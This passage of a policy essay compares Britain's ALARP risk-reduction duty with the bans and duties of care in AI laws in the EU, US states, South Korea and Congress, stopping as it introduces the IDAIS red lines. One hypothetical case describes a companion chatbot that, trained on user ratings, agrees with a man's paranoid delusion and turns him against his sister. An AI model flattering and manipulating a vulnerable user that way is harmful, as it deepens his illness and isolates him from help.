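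Limits need to be backed by a duty to reduce risk below them because they tend to be lax. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes an example in the country's rules on hazardous substances. For a chemical with serious effects and no known safe level of exposure, regulators normally set the maximum at the level that could reasonably be achieved in the most difficult kind of work. A factory with easier work could do much better, but a maximum alone would have given it no legal reason to try. The rules therefore also required every employer to bring exposure as far below the maximum as was reasonably practicable.

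An international prohibition on AI would be lax for a similar reason if its wording had to satisfy the most reluctant government. Britain has the longest experience of requiring further reduction of risks that are already below a limit, and its standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

### A duty first, then a limit

The test for when an employer may stop reducing risk comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case brought after an underground road collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. The Board argued that shoring up every road in every mine would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal held that "it is the risk that has to be weighed against the measures", according to UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), a guide for pipeline operators. The greater the risk, the less the cost counts. Employers can refuse a practicable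 precaution only if the money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, so they must still take precautions that cost somewhat more than they are worth.

With the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, Parliament applied the idea to nearly all work. A committee under Lord Robens had found that detailed safety rules had piled up and could not keep pace with industry. Above those rules, the Act put a general duty on employers to protect their workers, and members of the public whom their work affects, so far as is reasonably practicable. Breach is a crime, and an employer on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The courts have ruled that "risk" in the part of the Act protecting the public means the possibility of danger, so inspectors need not wait for an injury.

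Since the 1970s, British employers have carried a burden of proof for every risk their work creates, rather than for a short list of forbidden behaviours like Russell's. But that burden applies only once a prosecutor charges them.

An overall limit came much later. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. He thought risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion, but that people had too little information to form an opinion. HSE replied with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised it in 1992 after public comments and a second inquiry, and extended the approach to other industries in 2001. Britain therefore followed the reverse order of Segerie's plan for AI, which starts with prohibitions.

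HSE deliberately distinguishes a "tolerable" risk from an "acceptable" one. People are prepared to take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, whereas they live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, keep it under review and reduce it further when they can.

### Three regions of risk

| Region | Annual risk of death to one person | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons |
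| Tolerable | Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate, and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Maintain precautions, and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

HSE based these figures on risks people already ran. The highest risk that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE set the limit ten times lower for members of the public, on whom somebody else imposes the risk. One in a million was roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home.

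Michael Barnes, who led the second inquiry, into a plant at Hinkley Point, proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted that as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general. Barnes also proposed a ceiling of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE declined to make that a standard because the average depends on whether the operator counts temporary staff or people who never go near the radiation.

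HSE's upper limit differs from a red line as AI campaigners use the term, because it applies to a level of risk, whatever the activity, and an employer can get back under it with better safeguards. But bans on AI behaviour lack a figure for how small the chance of a violation must be before a developer may release a model, and HSE's limit could supply one.

HSE wrote in 2001 that the limits themselves "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the annual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers. Critics worry that people treat whatever the law does not forbid as approved. If British employers had treated the limit as a target, the most dangerous industries should have drifted towards it, but they hadn't. The evidence is imperfect because an industry's average hides its most dangerous jobs (HSE listed roofworkers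 among the riskier groups), and insurance, compensation claims and trade unions also reduce deaths. Still, it comes from how companies actually behaved under a lax limit, and it suggests that an enforceable duty that applies below the limit can prevent the drift.

### What the duty costs an employer

Suppose a factory has 1,000 workers, each of whom faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed there in any year. Over 20 years, the expected number of deaths is:

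1,000 workers × 1/10,000 a year × 20 years = 2

Each worker's risk is a tenth of the limit, so the employer can comply without reducing it further. Suppose a new safety system would halve the risk. Across many such factories, it would prevent an average of one death per factory.

To compare that benefit with the cost, HSE puts a price on it. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, values each fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 for the human loss and £570,000 for costs such as lost production. Such a figure measures what a small reduction in the risk of death is worth, added up over many people. *The Green Book 2026*, the Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, stresses that it is not the value of a life.

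The next step is to decide how lopsided the comparison must be before the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), which summarises HSE's view, expresses the test as a ratio. The employer may refuse the measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". The courts have never fixed this factor and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 3, the most the employer has to spend is:

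1 death prevented × £2,264,000 × 3 = £6,792,000

If the system costs less than about £6.8 million over the 20 years, or roughly £340 per worker per year, the employer has to install it. If the employer had to pay the whole cost at the start, the £6.8 million threshold would fall to about £5.8 million, because HSE discounts future safety benefits by 1.5% a year.

The duty continues after that. The risk is now 1 in 20,000, and a second measure that halved it again would prevent half an expected death, so the employer would have to spend up to £3.4 million on it. If the risk eventually reached 1 in a million, eliminating the rest would justify spending only about £136,000 over 20 years, even with the same factor. The obligation shrinks with the risk, so the employer never passes abruptly from heavy duties to none. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the draft AI Act for creating that kind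 of sudden drop in duties.

Most employers never do this calculation, because HSE expects them first to adopt established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. If other factories routinely fit the safety system, this one must too, and it can't use a calculation to justify leaving it out. HSE also disregards the employer's ability to pay.

### Proposals to bring the model to AI

AI researchers have adopted this model's upper limit more readily than its requirement to keep reducing risk below that limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that companies did not seem to use risk thresholds, which cap the probability of a harm of a given size, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a thousand deaths. Companies that had decided what was too risky to release had defined it by capability, such as whether a model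 could help a novice make a known pathogen. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend setting the risk threshold first, using it to choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from Berkeley, uses the language of the unacceptable region. It recommends wide margins of safety because estimates of AI risk are so uncertain. The paper grew out of two meetings in late 2024 of people from companies, government, universities and civil society, including Stuart Russell, though participants did not necessarily endorse the result.

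Under either kind of threshold, a developer whose model came in just under the line would have complied and would have no duty to reduce risk further, which is what critics of red lines object to.

Using ALARP would fill that gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists it among the tools that industries such as nuclear power use to manage risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes it for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies it to the narrower question of whether engineers should use a complex model, such as a neural network, in safety-critical work. It recommends that they estimate the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs, weigh it against the benefits, and compare the result with other methods, because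 too much pessimism blocks useful technology and too much optimism causes accidents.

ALARP fits that last case best. If a neural network replaces an older method of deciding when to repair a pipeline, engineers know roughly how often the old method failed and what a failure costs.

However, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* defines the principle as reducing risk until further reduction is "disproportionate" to the benefits, leaving out "grossly". That word tilts the test towards safety. Without it, the factory in the example would have to spend only £2.3 million.

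The large number of people who use some AI products is a reason to want a duty to reduce risk as well as a limit on it. If a chatbot with 100 million users gave each of them a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying because of something it told them, each user's risk would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, but about 100 people would die each year. HSE's limits on individual risk would not prevent this. An ALARP duty, with the same value and factor as before, would require the company to spend up to £680 million a year if that would prevent the deaths.

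In the late 1990s, the average person's chance of dying in a gas incident was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, but HSE still took enforcement action over unsafe heating in rented homes. The deaths that caused most concern happened because landlords skipped cheap checks, and the tenants were often young.

### What "acceptable" means in Article 9

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk, so the argument is about when they may stop reducing it. Under the Commission's draft, providers had to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and the remaining risk had to be "judged acceptable". *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) noted that this requirement applied to the remaining risk from each hazard and to the total. It defined acceptable risk, "or tolerable risk", as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's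 current values.

That definition treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, though HSE took care to distinguish them. In HSE's usage, a company that calls a risk tolerable admits that it has more to do, whereas a provider that judges a risk acceptable under the AI Act may think it has finished.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, criticized the draft from the opposite direction. They argued that the rule is unworkable if regulators read "as far as possible" narrowly. There is always another test to run or dataset to collect, so a company that makes CV-sorting software could never prove that it had removed all the bias that can be removed. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and made it clearer that these are value judgments.

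Fraser and Bello y Villarino took their idea of reasonableness from negligence law and EU rules on medical devices. A court deciding a negligence claim asks what a reasonable person would have done, given how likely and how serious the harm was and how burdensome precautions would have been. Makers of medical devices must reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the device's balance of risks and benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino added that such judgments need "civic legitimacy". They wanted regulators to issue detailed guidance or take part in the decisions, and they wanted people affected by the systems to have meaningful input.

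The final Act does not contain the cost-benefit test they favoured. It replaces "as far as possible" with "technically feasible", and covers only risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. It still does not define "acceptable".

Two companies selling the same hiring software could therefore read their duties very differently. One might think it must make every feasible improvement, however small the gain, while the other might accept its current level of bias and ignore a cheap fix that would halve it. ALARP would be clearer for both, since it requires the cheap fix and excuses improvements that cost far too much for what they achieve. The duties on hiring software do not apply yet, so no regulator has had to choose between the two readings.

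### Harms that nobody has counted

HSE's numbers depend on counting deaths, and nobody has a death rate for AI-assisted pandemics. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, because large releases of radioactivity from reactors had been too rare to provide a rate. They calculated one from how often components fail, then allowed for what they could not quantify, such as operators misunderstanding the state of the plant. HSE concluded in 1992 that good design could limit the effect of those factors to a less than tenfold increase in the chance of a large release, and put the total chance well below 1 in 100,000 a year.

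They could do this because a reactor has separate parts that fail in known ways and safety systems that act without an operator. AI developers have no comparable data about the parts of a language model, and deliberate attacks make past failure rates a poor guide to future ones.

The British system depends less on numerical estimates than its arithmetic suggests. HSE has proposed numerical criteria only for a few kinds of risk, mainly risks of death, and relies on good practice for most of the rest. An AI regulator could likewise require every developer to run the tests and keep the safeguards that competent developers use, without estimating the chance of disaster.

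For that to work, somebody other than the developers has to define good practice. HSE looks to legislation, official codes, standards bodies and industry associations, and reviews whether established practice is out of date. In 2022, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* found no harmonised standards for AI risk management and concluded that it was probably too early for a generally acknowledged state of the art to exist. If the leading AI companies define good practice themselves, the duty will require little more than they already do.

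ALARP also has trouble with extreme outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in an ordinary risk assessment would appear infinite. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem. But if the harm is infinite, no cost can be grossly disproportionate to it, so ALARP would either forbid the model or demand unlimited spending.

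Finite figures do not help much. With 8 billion people, HSE's value for preventing a death and a factor of 3, a company would have to spend up to £54 billion to remove a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. If the true chance were one in a billion, the figure would be £54 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, and HSE's value is meant for small changes in everyday risks, not for human extinction.

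HSE never relied on cost-benefit analysis alone for such cases. It wrote that some risks are unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Its criterion for large accidents treats the risk from a single industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure came from chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and HSE warned that it may not be valid for very different dangers such as a burst dam. The third view therefore still needs prohibitions for the worst outcomes, but it adds coverage of everything less severe.

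### Who sets the value, and who decides when to stop

The spending that ALARP requires depends on the value placed on preventing a death, and British officials do not all use the same value. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives about £2.4 million for a road death. The London Economic reported an academic study that put the proper value at £8.59 million, when the government was using about £1.8 million. With the study's figure, the factory in the example would have to spend up to £25.8 million instead of £6.8 million.

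Many AI harms have no official monetary value. A company would have to set its own figure for the harm to a qualified applicant who loses a job because of biased software, and if that figure were low enough, almost any precaution would look excessive.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI safety researchers on similar grounds, arguing that they have adopted risk assessments and safety cases without establishing the level of risk against which to judge a system. It cites Chauncey Starr, an engineer who studied how much risk societies accept from technology and held that acceptance cannot be separated from how people perceive and evaluate a risk.

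HSE similarly wrote in 1988 that these judgments belong to "the people who have to bear the risks" and not to experts alone. In Britain, two public inquiries examined the nuclear figures, HSE published the comments it received, and Parliament discussed the reports on Canvey Island. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a much simpler arrangement, in which a "risk owner" who considers further risk reduction grossly disproportionate may deploy the system. For an AI model, the risk owner would presumably be the company that wants to sell it.

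Companies can also use ALARP to justify doing less. An employer uses the same calculation to decide whether to buy a safety system or refuse one, and supplies the estimates itself. If a company uses cost-benefit analysis to reject a measure, HSE expects it to vary its assumptions and check whether the answer changes, and does not accept the analysis as the sole argument. The industrial risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, complain that people also misuse the numerical limits.

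Parts of the nuclear industry have the opposite complaint, that uncertainty about the duty adds cost and delay to projects. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* responds to these concerns. (BAT stands for "best available techniques", a related standard.) Some of the cost and delay comes from using a test that depends on judgment. A company can easily tell whether it has crossed a fixed limit, but it may argue with its regulator for months about whether it has done enough to reduce risk.

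British regulators can at least challenge an employer's claim that it has reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Nuclear inspectors work from a detailed guide, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, and an employer that stops reducing risk too early may have to defend its reasoning in a criminal court. An AI developer that merely writes ALARP into its own safety policy would do the calculation, choose the values and approve the result itself.

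## General duties of care and lists of banned practices in AI laws

A legislature that doesn't want AI companies to judge their own safety can either ban specific acts, as the EU did with its nine prohibited practices, or impose a duty of care, as Britain did for employers in 1974. A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

A list of banned practices covers only the acts it names, while a duty of care covers any harm that a sensible company would have foreseen. However, companies learn exactly what the duty requires only when a regulator issues guidance or a court decides a case. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing, with lawmakers settling the content of a precise rule before people act and courts settling the content of a general standard afterwards. A list therefore takes more work to write than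 a duty of care but less work to apply.

### How the two methods compare

A list of banned practices gives companies more certainty than a general duty of care, provided its wording is precise. A company usually knows whether it is selling a social scoring system, but a maker of CV-sorting software that is told only to take reasonable care has to guess how much testing for bias is enough. Legislatures often reduce that uncertainty with a safe harbour, under which a company that follows a named standard is legally presumed to have taken care. The named standard is often the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

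A general duty of care adapts to new harms more easily than a list of banned practices. When the European Commission drafted its bans on manipulation in 2021, ChatGPT did not exist, and nobody was worrying about chatbots that agree with whatever a lonely person tells them. Lawmakers have to amend a list to cover such a harm, while a duty of care covers it as soon as it becomes foreseeable. The first victims may still lose in court because nobody could have foreseen their harm.

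Breaking a listed ban is usually easier to prove than breaching a general duty of care. A regulator enforcing a ban has to show that the company did the banned thing and, if the ban depends on intent, what the company intended. Enforcing a duty normally requires showing that a careful company would have taken a precaution that was available. A victim seeking compensation must also show that the missing precaution caused the harm. Prosecutors have much less to prove under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, because the burden of proof falls on the employer.

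A ban also lets a regulator step in before anyone is hurt. People often invoke a duty of care by suing after an injury, which would be too late for an engineered pandemic, but a duty can also be enforced before an accident, as Britain's is.

### Colorado's duty and Texas's list

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American AI law built on a duty of care. It applied to AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies that built or used such systems had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Algorithmic discrimination included unlawful differences in results as well as deliberate bias, so a company could not excuse itself by saying that it meant no harm. An employer would be presumed to have taken reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, assessed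 its hiring software every year, told applicants about it and let rejected applicants appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

No company ever had to comply with the duty in Colorado's AI Act. Governor Jared Polis asked legislators to revise the Act when he signed it, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued to overturn it. The state then repealed and replaced it on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

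Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the yearly assessments and the risk management programmes. Companies must instead tell people when automated technology plays a part in an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human review. A rejected applicant can challenge her own result, but nobody has to look for bias that may have affected many others. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) is therefore generous in describing the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its real-world outcomes. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027, though Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that enforcement is suspended following xAI's suit.

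Texas began with a similar duty of care but ended up with a list of banned practices. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill, from December 2024, would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. After heavy criticism, he replaced it in March 2025 with a much shorter bill, which became law and took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Texas Act bans developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans systems intended to discriminate unlawfully, and systems whose sole purpose is to violate constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material. State agencies may not use AI for social scoring. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, depending mainly on whether the company could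 have fixed it.

Most of Texas's bans depend on intent, and under the Act unequal results alone are not enough to prove an intent to discriminate. CV software that unintentionally marks down women therefore does not violate the Act, although ordinary employment law still applies to the employer. The EU's final ban on manipulation, by contrast, does not depend on intent. Texas's bans come close to the prohibitions that critics of red lines describe as easy to accept, because few companies intend to do what the bans forbid, such as encouraging suicide.

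### California and New York settle on disclosure

California's SB 1047 would have applied a duty of care to catastrophic risks from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. It therefore combined a prohibition with a duty, although both depended on what counts as unreasonable.

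An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, which is closer to the burden of proof that Russell wants. Legislators softened this requirement after AI companies objected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them, and warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security". This is a version of the worry that people will treat anything a rule doesn't cover as safe.

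Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which contains neither the duty nor the ban on release. Developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its promises or misleads the public about its risks. A company that makes fewer promises has fewer it can break, so companies largely decide what the law requires of them.

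New York came closest to enacting a red line for advanced models. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The 2026 amendments removed that prohibition and rewrote most of the Act to resemble California's law. The maximum penalty for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. The amended Act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, tighter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

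Illinois has since added independent audits, which California left out. Its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed this summer, requires large developers to undergo these audits and disclose their risks, according to NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026). An auditor can show that a company is ignoring its own policy, but cannot make the company adopt a better one unless the law also sets a standard for the policy.

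The California and New York laws deal only with disasters. Before either bill became law, Fitzgerald's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* put the level of harm they addressed at dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The laws don't cover harm done to people one at a time, however many people are harmed.

### Duties without bans in South Korea, and principles without force in Europe

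South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, takes the opposite approach to Texas, imposing duties on AI companies but banning no AI practice. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output. Those that provide "high-impact" AI, a category that includes hiring and loan decisions, must have a risk management plan, explain results where technically feasible, protect users and keep people in charge. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The CV company would therefore have continuing duties even if its product were nothing like the practices campaigners want banned.

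But the Act gives companies little reason to fear breaking these duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. When the Act took effect, officials said that no Korean model yet met the criteria for the duties on the most powerful systems. The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, which may matter more than the fine. The Act also has no provision against systems that are objectionable because of their purpose, such as social scoring. An operator could run a social scoring system without breaking the Act if it documented and supervised the system carefully, although privacy law might prevent this.

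The European Parliament proposed something broader in June 2023. Its version of the AI Act kept the bans and the duties on high-risk systems, and added an article of general principles for every AI system the Act covered. Companies would have had to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, under which an AI system should:

- remain under people's control
- work reliably and withstand misuse
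- respect privacy and use good-quality data
- be traceable, and let people know they are dealing with AI
- treat different groups of people fairly
- benefit society and avoid harming the environment

The Parliament's article would have put a general duty beneath the list of bans and closed the "cliff edge" that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised in the Commission's draft. The duty would have been hard to enforce because it required only "best efforts", and a regulator would have struggled to show that a shopping app had neglected social well-being. For high-risk systems, the Parliament's text treated the principles as met if the company complied with the detailed requirements, so the article would have mattered most for products not covered by other rules.

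The final Act has no such article. Its preamble cites seven similar principles from the Commission's expert group and describes them as non-binding. Companies may adopt voluntary codes for products outside the regulated tiers.

### What Congress has considered

The United States has no general federal AI law, but members of Congress from both parties proposed several in 2026. Senate negotiators came closest to a duty of care. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that their proposal would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" and would let the government go to federal court to block the release of certain models. Three days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, Rozen added that companies would have to show that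 they were taking reasonable precautions. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, and the power to block a release would act as a case-by-case prohibition.

The same draft would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A coalition led by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate on 16 September to ask for mandatory standards set by the government, independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September.

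On the same day, Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and make companies share new models with the government before releasing them (Grube 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). The bill would give officials early access to models rather than ban practices or impose a duty of care, and its effect would depend on what the board could do about a bad model. The senators asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, and Senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

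Schatz is also one of four sponsors, two from each party, of a narrower bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported its introduction on 24 September. The states had already settled on disclosure, and it again drew support from both parties.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a bipartisan House discussion draft from June, defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" by weighing a model's risks against its anticipated benefits. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, uses the same term. A test of this kind can require much less than a duty of care. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $10 billion and has an expected cost in catastrophes of $1 billion, and a $1 million safeguard would halve that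 cost. The benefits already exceed the risks, so the developer could pass a simple comparison without the safeguard. Reasonable care would require the safeguard, because it would prevent $500 million in expected harm for $1 million.

The June draft would also override state AI regulation for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

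Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 23 September comes closest to combining a red line with a regulator. According to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. A department with general powers could impose duties on permitted systems as well as enforce the ban. Neither this bill nor any other in this group has become law.

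### Which provisions survived

Critics of red lines expect bans to pass and general duties of care to fail, and Colorado and Texas fit that prediction. Colorado's duty of care never took effect, and Texas dropped its duty before passing a list of bans.

California and New York do not fit well with the pattern of legislators dropping general duties of care but keeping bans, because both states dropped the ban too. New York removed its ban on releasing dangerous models but kept the obligations to publish policies and report incidents. South Korea passed duties and no bans. A better summary is that legislators kept the rules that required little of companies. A ban requires little if it covers only deliberate wrongdoing, and a duty requires little if the company writes its own standard or the fine is trivial.

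Lobbying is only part of the explanation. Newsom and Polis had objections of their own, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government, worried about overregulation, has opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models. We also have only a handful of cases, nearly all from one country over two years.

None of the enacted laws discussed here combines a list of bans with a general duty covering the same harms. SB 1047, the first version of the RAISE Act and the European Parliament's text all did so in some form, but none became law with that combination.

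General law still covers some of the conduct that a list of bans omits. American companies owe a duty of care under ordinary negligence law, and Texas's bans add to that duty. So a proponent of red lines can fairly say that a bare list is safe where strong general law also applies. A federal law that overrides state rules could weaken that protection. Negligence claims would survive if Congress overrode only state AI statutes, but if it also blocked claims in court, it could remove the general duty and leave only a few prohibitions.

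### A chatbot that feeds a delusion

In a hypothetical case, a 45-year-old man talks to a companion chatbot for several hours a day. He begins to suspect that his neighbours are listening through the walls. The chatbot agrees and praises his insight, because its developer trained it on users' ratings and users like agreement. When his sister urges him to see a doctor, the chatbot suggests that she may be involved. He stops taking his medication, loses his job and ends up in hospital.

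The attorney general would probably find no matching ban in the Texas Act, which does not list feeding a delusion. Stopping medication might count as physical self-harm, but the attorney general would still have to prove that the company intentionally aimed to encourage it, when it had aimed only to keep the man subscribed. The answer would probably be the same if the company had known for months that its chatbot did this to people, because knowing about a harm is different from aiming at it. The man could not sue under the Act himself.

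The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), introduced in the US Senate by Senator Dick Durbin, would give the case a different outcome. It would make a developer liable for harm caused by failing to use reasonable care in designing its product, and the man would only have to prove that his claim was more likely true than not. His lawyers would ask what the company knew and could have done. Internal tests showing that the chatbot agreed with delusional users would be strong evidence, as would a fix that engineers proposed and managers turned down.

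American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the chatbot has a million users, one in 10,000 of them suffers a serious episode because of it each year, and each episode does $50,000 of harm:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × $50,000 = $5 million a year

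If retraining the model would prevent 60% of these episodes, it would save $3 million a year, and a company that refused to spend $2 million a year on it would be negligent. The British test, with the disproportion factor of 3 from the factory example, would require the company to spend up to $9 million a year. No jury would have figures this precise, and the company would argue that the man was already ill and that the chatbot had only failed to cure him. He might wait years for a verdict and might lose.

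The AI LEAD Act is still only a bill, so for now someone harmed by a chatbot would have to rely on state negligence and product liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over her son's suicide, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. The general duty that has helped chatbot victims most so far therefore predates AI legislation.

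Congress is also considering narrower rules for chatbots. According to PYMNTS, the GUARD Act, which a committee sent to the full U.S. Senate in May 2026, would require age checks and disclosures and let the Justice Department specify which interactions are prohibited. Letting officials extend the list of prohibited interactions would help it keep up with new harms. *Kelly Introduces Bipartisan Senior Chatbot Protection Act*, from Senator Kelly's office, describes a bill that would make companies take steps against designs that encourage excessive reliance or discourage people from seeking help from family or professionals. The chatbot did almost exactly this when it turned the man against his sister. But he is 45, and the GUARD Act is mainly meant to protect children and the Kelly bill to protect older people.

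## What the IDAIS scientists' statements ask for besides red lines

Legislators in California and New York dropped their most demanding rules to get their governors to sign the bills. Scientists writing a joint statement don't need to win votes, so they can ask for bans, requirements for permitted systems, or both.

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Meetings followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organises them and, according to IDAIS, takes no funding from corporate AI labs. Each meeting has ended with a short consensus statement.

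Most signatories are Chinese or Western academics, including Geoffrey Hinton, who joined in Beijing. A few work for AI developers, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, who signed in Beijing, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice. All the signatories signed as individuals, so none of their employers promised anything.

### Oxford: shut down whatever crosses

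The Oxford group asked governments to define red lines, though it named no particular ones itself, and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with every copy. Developers would also have to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross the lines, before deployment for all systems and also during training for the most advanced models. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text.

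The other requests in the Oxford statement did not mention the red lines. The scientists wanted governments to register the creation, sale and use of models above a certain capability, monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. They wanted independent auditors to check the information security and safety of the most advanced models. Developers would also have to give the authorities "comprehensive risk assessments", their risk management policies and predictions of how their systems would behave after release.

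A comprehensive assessment of the model behind a companion chatbot should consider whether the model might feed a user's delusions, so this request is closer to ordinary risk management than almost anything in the later statements. But the developer would only have to share the assessment. The scientists did not ask governments to make developers reduce the risks they found. The request may also cover only companies that build frontier models, because it follows a request about those models.

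### Beijing: five lines and what surrounds them

In March 2024 the Beijing group wrote the list that most people mean when they refer to the IDAIS red lines. Under it, no AI system should:

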